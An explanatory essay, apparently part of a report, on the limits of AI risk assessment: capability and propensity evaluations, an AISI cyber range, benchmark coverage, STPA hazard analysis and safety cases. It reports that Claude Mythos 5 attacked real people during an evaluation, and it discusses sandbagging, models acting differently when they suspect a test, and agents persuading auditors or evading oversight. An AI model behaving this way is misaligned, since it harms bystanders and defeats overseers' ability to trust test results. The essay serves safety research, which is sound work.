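Finally, the evaluators draw a conclusion about risk, which requires assumptions the test can't check. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, it will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. But real attackers don't draw their problems from that set, and they may find an approach the evaluators never tried.

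### Why success proves more than failure

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argue that evaluations can show what a model is able to do but not what it is unable to do. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model that completes a task is able to complete it, at least under the conditions of the test.
2. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have failed to draw it out.
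3. Evaluators have no principled way to tell how close their elicitation came to the best possible.
4. Better tools, scaffolds or further training can turn a model's failures into successes later.

It follows that a success sets a lower bound on a model's ability, while a failure sets no upper bound.

The first premise is hard to dispute as long as the model really did the task. Evaluators have to check that it did, because models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, according to Bengio and colleagues.

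Good evidence supports the fourth premise. In CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team then gave the same model a new scaffold, called Project Naptime. With it, the model exploited 71% of those flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Someone relying on the first result would have badly underestimated what attackers could do with GPT-4 Turbo.

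That example is from 2024, and the gap may be smaller for newer models. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that future systems may need less help from scaffolds because developers train them to work as agents, though they call this very uncertain. They add that even with better scaffolds, a model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skill while working on the whole, since models can learn from what they read and try during a task.

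The argument depends most on the third premise. If results stop improving as a team adds effort, that is some evidence that the model has reached its limit. But a team that had spent months refining the original CyberSecEval prompts might have seen the same levelling-off and still missed what a different scaffold could do.

### What 300 failures would show

Statistics can put an upper limit on a success rate, but only for the test that the evaluators ran. Suppose a model makes 300 independent attempts at a task and never succeeds. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 300 straight failures is

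(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a model's true success rate on a task were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts would be about 5%. Evaluators who see none in 300 attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. The upper limit after zero successes in n attempts is approximately 3/n, so lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts. The approximation is rough for small samples: with 12 attempts it gives 25%, while the exact limit is 22%.

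The 1% limit applies only to the tasks, effort and conditions in the sample, not to a different scaffold or a longer time limit. Nobody could have inferred the 71% from the original CyberSecEval score, even if its confidence interval had been very narrow.

The attempts also have to be independent. If a broken tool stops the model at the same point in all 300 attempts, those failures provide about as much evidence as one.

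Even a low success rate per attempt may be too high. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Long evaluations rarely include as many as 300 attempts. Two models solved AISI's hardest range, and a typical successful run with the cheaper one cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000. A large developer could afford this, but the money might be better spent on several different tasks than on repeating one.

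### When a claim of inability can hold

To assess misuse risk, developers need to know whether the people they are worried about could get dangerous help from a model, which seldom requires knowing the most it could ever do. Evaluators can have advantages over those people, such as a version with no safety training or permission to train the model for the dangerous task. If a team with these advantages still can't get dangerous help from the model, an amateur using the public version probably can't either.

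Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but with conditions. The main condition is that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or somebody steals them. A hostile government might match the evaluators anyway. They think that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet these conditions and very probably missed important threats.

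A safety margin makes the claim stronger. If a model fails at tasks far easier than the dangerous one, even after a specialist team has trained it to do them, a moderate improvement in elicitation is unlikely to make it dangerous. The jump from 5% to 71% suggests that the margin has to be large.

It also requires a reliable order of difficulty, which is harder to establish than it sounds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests by an outside evaluator on real software and hardware, with challenges at four levels.

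| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Neither model solved an Elite challenge, but GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on Hard challenges, so it is hard to claim confidently that Elite problems are beyond it. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. This may be because there were few challenges at each level, or because the labels don't match what models find difficult.

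A claim that a model cannot do something has to be narrow to withstand these objections. For example, a developer might report that a specialist team spent a month training a model for a set of tasks that a novice finishes in a day, and that the model then failed all 300 attempts. The developer could use this result as one step in a larger argument for safety, but would need to check it again when better tools came out.

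Developers of the most capable models have found even narrow claims hard to make. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Before OpenAI settled on a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that level. In both cases the developers treated the lack of proof as a reason for caution, which is sensible if a model's failure on a test can't establish that it is safe.

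### The UK's hardest cyber range

Zero Energy, the cyber range that AISI reported on in December 2026, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted weak route. The models' only guidance was their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They started with a connection to the network but no login details.

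Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run as 5 hours 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50. The model's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

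GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 attempts, which puts its success rate on that network above 78% with 95% confidence. These runs are good evidence that the model could break into the same network again, but they are little help in predicting how its success would vary from one company to another.

AISI also found that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This makes it less likely that they were just repeating known attacks from their training data.

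Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a detailed account of the test conditions. The most important are below.

| Condition | Compared with an attack on a real company |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Easier than using the public version |
| Automated protection was on, but no person or AI responded to incidents | Easier than facing an active security team |
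| A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended | Easier than starting from outside |
| One group of Windows protections was off for technical reasons | Easier where a company uses them |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No human guided the models | Harder than for a skilled person working with a model |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that, because of the setup error, the models in effect began like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. AISI therefore learned more about what the models can do once inside than about whether they can get in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

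The range's lack of a security team is probably its biggest difference from a well-defended company. A 15-hour attack would give defenders time to notice something odd and cut off access. The result shows that good configuration and automated protection, of the kind AISI used, may not be enough when nobody is watching, as is the case at night in many smaller companies. It doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do serious damage on a live network.

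AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A criminal who already knows a target and can correct the model's mistakes might do better than the model alone, so the test could understate that threat.

News reports emphasized the contrast between five hours and five months. Thesis9 points out that the five months is how long AISI took to build the range, not how long human attackers would need to break into it. A human baseline would have made the result easier to interpret.

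GPT-5.6 Sol's failures illustrate Barnett and Thiergart's point. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts, and it treats even the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A company that took GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as proof that its own network was safe from the model would be making the mistake described in the second premise.

### What a model can do and what it would do

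The range tested capability, which is what a model can do when somebody wants it to. AISI told the models to break in, so their success is no evidence that they would attack a network without being told to. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, testers might give it an ordinary programming task, leave another user's password within reach and see whether it uses the password to finish faster.

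Capability matters for nearly every threat, since a model can't cause harm it lacks the ability to cause. Propensity matters most when the model itself might cause the harm. When a criminal uses a model to attack a system, the intention comes from the criminal, but an AI agent that breaks into a system while doing some other job does so because of its own tendencies.

Barnett and Thiergart find the same imbalance here as with capability. Some evaluators use honeypots, situations where a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. If the model does the harm, the evaluators have found a problem. If it behaves well, it may be safe, but it may also have recognised the test, or the situation may not have been one that would prompt it to cause harm. They conclude that honeypots can never provide robust evidence that a model is aligned, meaning that its tendencies would not lead it to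 cause harm even in new situations.

They also see a particular difficulty with autonomous systems. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to be better than human attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. But a model acting for itself might use its abilities better than any evaluator could, so outperforming human attackers would not show the most it could do.

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. This gave researchers an unusual chance to study propensity, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real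 people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

These results make it risky to dismiss a model's bad behaviour on the grounds that it thought nothing was real. In the original incident, Mythos 5 thought this and was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

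### When models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of AISI's test runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), summarises AISI's publication.

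A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and can reach that conclusion without changing what it does. The 96% is therefore not the share of runs in which awareness affected the result. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to that in its automated audits, where a judge model reviewed evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 and scored how far the model treated a situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The score was at least 6 out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a reader who knows only that awareness is common can't tell how much to discount a good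 result.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines capability tests less than propensity tests, because suspicion does not give the model skills it lacks. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra had been certain that Zero Energy was a simulation, it would still have had to find a way through the network, so its success would still prove ability. But a model that leaves the other user's password alone in a test may do so because it expects someone to check. Evaluators want to know what it would do when it doesn't expect a check, and the test may not show that.

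A model could also recognise a test of dangerous capabilities and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This gives evaluators another reason to distrust failures, but it does not weaken the evidence from successes. Barnett and Thiergart note that further training on the task might bring out the hidden capability where people can supply good examples. It would not work for capabilities beyond human ability, since nobody has examples to train on.

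Recent experiments on how awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour have given mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a forbidden shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

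Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in practice. Most people worry about the opposite problem, that models behave better when they suspect a test.

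In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's finding, because the added line not only mentioned a test but also revealed that the test was about behaviour. If so, evaluators should worry less about whether a model can infer that it is being tested and more about whether it can infer what they are looking for.

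Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is the best available check on a propensity evaluation. Usually only developers and their partners have the data, and the comparison comes too late to inform the initial decision on whether to release a model.

### Is "medium" the right rating?

The CARMA table gives evaluations a single rating as a proxy, but the rating an evaluation deserves depends heavily on its result. The Zero Energy successes deserve a high rating as evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do to a network of that kind. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would deserve a low rating as evidence that the model is safe.

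Even a clear success is only partial evidence about risk. Two models tested with safeguards off could get identical results on the range and still pose very different risks to the public.

CARMA's 2025 rating of "medium" for evaluations is a reasonable average, and CARMA is right to rank them above benchmarks. Testing whether a model can break into a realistic network is much closer to the actual harm than testing whether it refuses a list of requests, and testers who push for the best performance are less likely to mistake the effects of a bad prompt for a lack of skill. The rating now looks generous for propensity tests, though, because a model has since considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. A developer that relies on good behaviour in such tests should at least show that the model behaves the same way when it has no reason to suspect it is being tested.

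## Fine-grained detail and breadth of coverage

AISI's Zero Energy range produced detailed evidence about one hazard, a model breaking into a company network, but none about fraud or biological weapons. The CARMA table therefore has separate ratings for fine grain (how much detail a method gives about the risks it examines) and coverage (how much of the range of possible harms it examines).

An assessment can be detailed but narrow, or broad but coarse. RepliBench tests whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, count 86 tasks in it, all on that one hazard, so an assessor can see which stage of copying a model fails at. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues reviews eight areas of risk, from cyberattacks to the labour market, but a developer couldn't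 use it to learn which stages of an attack its model can carry out. An assessment can also be both narrow and coarse, such as a checklist that covers only whether a company has a policy on hacking.

Assessments that are both broad and detailed are rare because they are expensive. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit, with the higher levels examining the full range of a company's systems, procedures and risks. They judge that the top two are not yet feasible.

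### Two models with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten types of harm. Two invented models each give 50 unsafe answers.

| Prompts | Unsafe answers, model A | Unsafe answers, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 5 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Nine other types | 45 of 900 (5 for each type) | 0 of 900 |
| Total | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

Model B would assist with half of requests for help with a biological weapon, but model A with only one in 20. The average doesn't show this difference, or that a good filter on one subject would fix all of model B's failures. Reporting the results by type makes the assessment more fine-grained without adding prompts.

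Now suppose the benchmark's makers had left out biological weapons. Model A would fail 45 of 900 prompts and model B would fail none. Model B would look safe, and because of this failure of coverage, no breakdown of the results could reveal its problem with biological weapons.

With a fixed budget, covering more types of harm means testing each in less detail. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts could have 100 prompts for each of ten types of harm, or ten prompts for each of 100 types. If a model has no failures on 100 prompts of one type, its failure rate for such prompts is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If it has no failures on ten prompts, the rate is only known to be below about 26% with the same confidence.

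Real models differ in similar ways. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. AgentHarm covers harmful requests, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover hidden malicious instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
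|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 35B have the same average, 0.32, but different weaknesses. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured how well the four benchmarks' rankings agreed on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order) and got 0.10. Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them, but the models' ranks still changed greatly among the other three benchmarks.

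### What counts as covered

The two columns for hidden instructions show why a list of covered topics can mislead. GPT-5.4 obeyed the hidden instructions throughout AgentDojo but never in InjecAgent. An assessor who ran only InjecAgent could mark this kind of attack as covered and wrongly conclude that the model resists it.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness across the 40 agent benchmarks they reviewed. Seven focus on risks from an agent's memory, but the six devoted to that subject all simulate an attacker who corrupts what the agent remembers or looks up. None tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long session to save space. This failure needs no attacker and has already happened in real use.

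Counting threat models is a crude way to measure coverage, since ten variations on ransomware would count as ten threat models. An assessor needs a list of distinct harms to check coverage against. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used the risk categories of the European Union's AI rules to sort 194,955 benchmark questions. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or do AI research. The gap has since narrowed. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) draws on 19 public benchmarks for evidence on four risks, including loss of control. It links each benchmark to specific harms and those harms to the four risks, so a reader can check what a score is meant to be evidence of.

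### The case for breadth and the case for depth

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that assessors can rarely have both depth and breadth, and they choose breadth. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than "an excellent answer to the wrong question". For example, a company could spend a year measuring its model's hacking skill precisely and learn nothing about whether millions of users were becoming dependent on the model. They accept that their approach may give each path to harm less attention than a specialised method would, but they expect it to catch risks that narrow methods miss, such as those that arise when several abilities combine.

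The case for depth is strongest when assessors already know which hazards are worst. Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that if threat modelling has identified particularly concerning hazards, safety work should focus on preventing them rather than on covering every hazard. An evaluation that lacks depth can also produce a badly wrong result, as CyberSecEval 2 first did for GPT-4 Turbo, and a quick review of many hazards would probably have stopped at that result.

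Whether to favor detail or breadth depends on whether assessors have already identified the worst hazards. They probably have for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but there is much less reason for confidence about AI agents working together in new settings. A sensible compromise is to search broadly first and then study the gravest hazards in depth, as long as assessors don't discard a grave hazard too early in the first pass.

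The EU's Code of Practice, which AI developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, guards against that mistake. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, developers must search for risks from their model's capabilities and likely uses. They must also assess four named risks, whatever that search finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

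### Searching by the features of a system

One way to search systematically is to work through a taxonomy, an organised list of categories. Wisakanto and colleagues built theirs by asking what an AI system needs in order to perceive, act on and affect the world. It has four main categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or using software tools
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or computer security
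- affordances, meaning the access and surroundings that let the system act, such as a connection to a company's email
- impact domains, meaning where harm would occur, whether to individuals, society or the biosphere

These divide into about 60 narrower aspects, and then into clusters of hazards and individual hazards. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach while holding the others fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. For example, if a model with today's writing skills gained access to email, it could send fraudulent messages from a real employee's account.

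The assessor also considers harm the model could cause through competence, such as the fraudulent emails, and through incompetence, such as misreading an instruction and sending confidential files to every customer. The assessor then considers how aspects might combine, since email access is more dangerous in a system that also understands human psychology.

Wisakanto and colleagues present the individual hazards in the list as examples and do not claim that it is exhaustive. Assessors have to add their own, for instance by adapting catalogues of known hacking techniques.

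### Searching by who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the way a system is controlled. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, trace it to the engineer Nancy Leveson's insight that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems don't begin with a broken part. They begin with unsafe interactions between parts that are all working as designed. Engineers already use STPA in aviation, rail and car-making. It has four stages:

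1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of the people, teams and programs that control the system, with the instructions they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each instruction, ask how it could become unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe instruction.

The third stage uses the same four questions every time. For example, a safety team that can shut down an AI agent might fail to do so when the agent is stealing data, shut it down when nothing is wrong, shut it down too late, or keep it off for too long.

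Mylius applied STPA to an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send the company's secret code to outsiders. The safeguards included monitoring software, a human auditor and a team that could shut the agent down. The analysis found several kinds of causes: commercial pressure could delay a shutdown, a software bug could make a safeguard fail silently, and the agent could persuade the auditor to approve suspicious work. Testing the agent alone would reveal neither the technical condition for the last cause, that the agent has a way to address the auditor, nor the human one, that the auditor can be persuaded.

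Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, and suggests using it to check the coverage of safety cases and other existing methods.

### Whether a systematic search finds more

Mylius's study demonstrates STPA but is weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives. The study followed up one of six losses, one of 18 hazards and four unsafe actions. Mylius compared the results with a published sketch of a safety case for the same situation, but that sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. No second team spent the same time on the problem using another method. Mylius also says other systematic methods might have reached similar results.

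In a pilot at Google that Mylius describes, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a real system. Doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot dealt with the reliability of Google's services, and causes are easier to recognise after an incident than before it.

Tetteh and colleagues tested a version of STPA in which language models do much of the analysis. Their program creates a blank for every combination of instruction and failure type, and the model must either fill it or explain why it doesn't apply. They ran the program on its own design to see how many of 29 known safety principles it would recover. A strong pair of models recovered 26 and a weaker pair only 15, although both had the same blanks to fill. The scoring looked for matching phrases, so it shows whether the analysis mentioned a principle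 but is a weak measure of how well the analysis handled it. Even when a systematic method ensures that every question on its list is asked, the quality of the answers depends on who answers them.

A fair trial would give several similar teams the same system and the same number of hours. Some would use STPA, some a taxonomy and some their usual approach. Experts would then judge how plausible and serious each hazard was, without knowing which team had found it. Mylius proposes a smaller pilot, in which one or two people at an AI company apply STPA to a single threat and the company compares the results with its existing list of hazards.

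### Hazards nobody has thought of

A systematic search can be only as complete as its starting list or diagram. If the analyst leaves a person or program out of an STPA diagram, the later stages won't cover it. For example, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI evaluation. An analyst who had drawn only the finished product and its customers would have missed the test itself as a source of harm.

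Comparing two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it has also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 24 / 0.6, or 40. The teams have found 36 between them, so about four remain. But this assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Teams that have read the same papers will tend to miss the same hazards, so the number missed is probably higher.

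No assessor can claim that a method covers unknown hazards, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method. Assessors can at least state which known risks they left out, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found such statements for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks it reviewed.

### The ratings for detail and coverage

CARMA rates evaluations high for detail and low for coverage, which fits both RepliBench and Zero Energy. It rates benchmarks medium for coverage, perhaps because their makers can add another type of harm by writing more prompts, while evaluators may have to build a new test environment. The table doesn't make clear whether it rates a single evaluation or a developer's whole programme of evaluations, which could cover far more.

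Responsible scaling policies are rated low on both detail and coverage. The evidence for low coverage is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. These scores reflect what the policies promise, and companies may do more in practice. The low rating for detail is more debatable. The policies sort risks into a few broad levels, but they do so using evaluations, which CARMA rates high for detail.

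Deep bespoke audits are rated high for detail and low for coverage, which is fair for a single audit of a single risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI, and to examine the whole company as well as its models. They accept that individual audits may be narrow as long as the audits together cover everything, so someone has to track what no audit has covered.

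PRA rates high for coverage and medium for detail, which is consistent with its designers' choice of breadth. The taxonomy gives assessors good prompts, but Wisakanto and colleagues warn that people may fixate on the listed examples and overlook more unusual risks. They list large public case studies as future work. Such studies would let outsiders compare the hazards identified using PRA with those identified using other methods for the same system.

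## Robustness and safety cases

Even a broad, detailed risk assessment can rest on a false assumption. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that when assumptions about a system's behaviour or its mitigations fail, the entire assessment may become invalid. In their table, they rate PRA high and safety cases low for robustness to mitigation failure. The low rating is surprising because developers often write safety cases to explain why their safeguards are good enough, and the same table gives safety cases a high rating as a proxy for safety. Whether the low rating is fair depends partly on what "robust" means.

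### Three meanings of robustness

In the CARMA table, robustness means allowing for failed safeguards in the estimate of the risk.

An argument can also be robust to a false premise. Suppose a developer argues that the risk of criminals using its model for hacking is acceptable because it has identity checks and a filter. If the identity checks turn out to be useless, the conclusion still holds if the filter alone keeps the risk acceptable, but it fails if the developer settled for a weak filter because it trusted the checks.

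Finally, people sometimes use "robust" to mean reliable. A safety case is robust in this sense if a second team with the same evidence would reach the same verdict.

An assessment can have one of these properties and lack another. A team might carefully estimate how often a filter fails and still have an argument that no longer holds if that one estimate is wrong. Two teams might agree on a verdict because both overlooked the same problem.

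### How a safety case works, step by step

According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, adopted them later. Suppose a developer wants to offer a model with strong hacking skills to verified businesses. Its safety case would have these parts:

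1. **Top claim.** Offering the model to these customers will lead to less than one additional serious cyberattack a year.
2. **Context.** The claim applies to one version of the model, with stated tools and safeguards, for the next six months. If the developer opens the model to the public, it needs a new case.
3. **Sub-claims.** Criminals rarely pass the identity checks, the filter blocks most harmful requests from those who do, and staff quickly suspend customers who misuse the model.
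4. **Argument.** The developer explains why the sub-claims together are enough to support the top claim, and why the evidence supports each sub-claim.
5. **Evidence.** This might include red-teaming results, records of past suspensions and tests of the identity checks.
6. **Defeaters.** These are reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate.

It is easy to leave out of a safety case the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, point to a published AI example that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The evidence might be that a model failed 300 hacking tasks, but that supports the claim only if someone explains why the tasks resemble real attacks and why attackers would not get better results from the model than the testers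 did.

A defeater can apply to the claim, the evidence or the reasoning that connects them. In the example, a verified customer may already have used the model in an attack, which would count directly against the claim about identity checks. The red team may have tested an older filter, which would make its results poor evidence about the current one. Or the tests may have been sound but lasted only two weeks, while a criminal group could spend months looking for a way past the filter.

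The developer can respond to a defeater by providing new evidence, adopting a better safeguard or narrowing the claim. If it can do none of these, it should leave the defeater in the document and lower its confidence in the conclusion.

### Does one weak link sink the argument?

A common objection to safety cases is that a long argument is only as good as its weakest premise. Suppose a case has eight claims that must all be true, and each has a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight are true is

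0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

So an argument made entirely of strong claims may have a one in three chance of containing a false one. If the eight claims are not independent, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from 60% to 95%. It is 60% if no two claims are ever false together, because the eight 5% chances of failure then add up to 40%, and 95% if all eight are false in exactly the same circumstances. Replacing one of the eight with a claim that is only 50% likely lowers the probability to 35% if the claims are independent, and strengthening the other seven could not raise it above 50%.

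The calculation is different when the claims are alternatives. Suppose that either the filter or the identity checks would be enough to keep the risk acceptable, and that each has an 80% chance of working. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The chance rises to 20% if they always fail together, and to about 11% if half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as a faulty software update.

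Dependence between claims therefore helps when all of them have to be true, because their failures coincide and the argument has fewer separate ways to go wrong. If one claim is meant to back up another, though, coinciding failures remove most of the benefit of the backup.

A system can also be safe even if its safety case has a false premise. In the example with eight claims, the argument has a 66% chance of being sound, assuming its reasoning is valid. There is a 34% chance that it fails to establish its conclusion, which might still be true for other reasons.

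### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument of this kind about two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The threat is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to cause a catastrophe. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the eight pathways that Anthropic considered, including sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of future models and undermining decisions in major governments.

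Misalignment here means, roughly, that something in a model's processing pushes it towards behaviour that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes do not count. Anthropic calls misalignment pervasive if it appears in such a broad range of situations that training or testing would probably reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. "Covert capabilities" are, roughly, abilities that would let a model misbehave without human overseers noticing.

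The table paraphrases the eight claims. The roles in the last column follow from how the claims fit together.

| Claim | What Anthropic argues | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Required, and supports many of the others |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Has Claim 5 as a fallback |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Has Claim 6 as a fallback |
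| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Has Claim 5 as a fallback |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Fallback for Claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Fallback for Claim 3 |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Required, with no fallback |
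| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low | Required, with no fallback |

This argument is less fragile than a chain of eight required claims. Suppose again that each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true. Claims 1, 7 and 8 must all be true, which has a probability of 0.857. Either Claim 5 or both Claims 2 and 4 must also be true (0.995), and so must either Claim 3 or Claim 6 (0.9975). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 85%, compared with 66% for the simple chain. Nearly all of the remaining doubt comes from Claims 1, 7 and 8, which have no fallback.

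The 95% figures are invented, and Anthropic's wording suggests that the figure for Claim 6 should be lower. thezvi also objects that Claims 3 and 6 would tend to fail together, because if a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody had noticed, Anthropic would probably not have prevented the harm either. In the extreme case, where Claim 6 is false whenever Claim 3 is, the total falls to about 81%.

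According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of the other seven claims depend on Claim 1 and would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. The company would then have less reason to trust reassuring test results, and its safeguards would be less likely to catch a misbehaving model. The calculation above allows for this by treating Claim 1 as a requirement. But counting the test results and the safeguards as two separate reasons for confidence would overstate the strength of the case, because both depend on Claim 1.

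The support for Claim 3 has a similar structure. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It judges that its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment unlikely. It considers its experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the way it trained the current models, each to make it "somewhat unlikely". No single reason is enough to justify "very unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence than any one of them, but only to the extent that they are independent. Past experience and current assessments both depend on Anthropic's ability to notice misalignment, so they are partly the same evidence.

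### Does Anthropic's case deserve the "low" rating?

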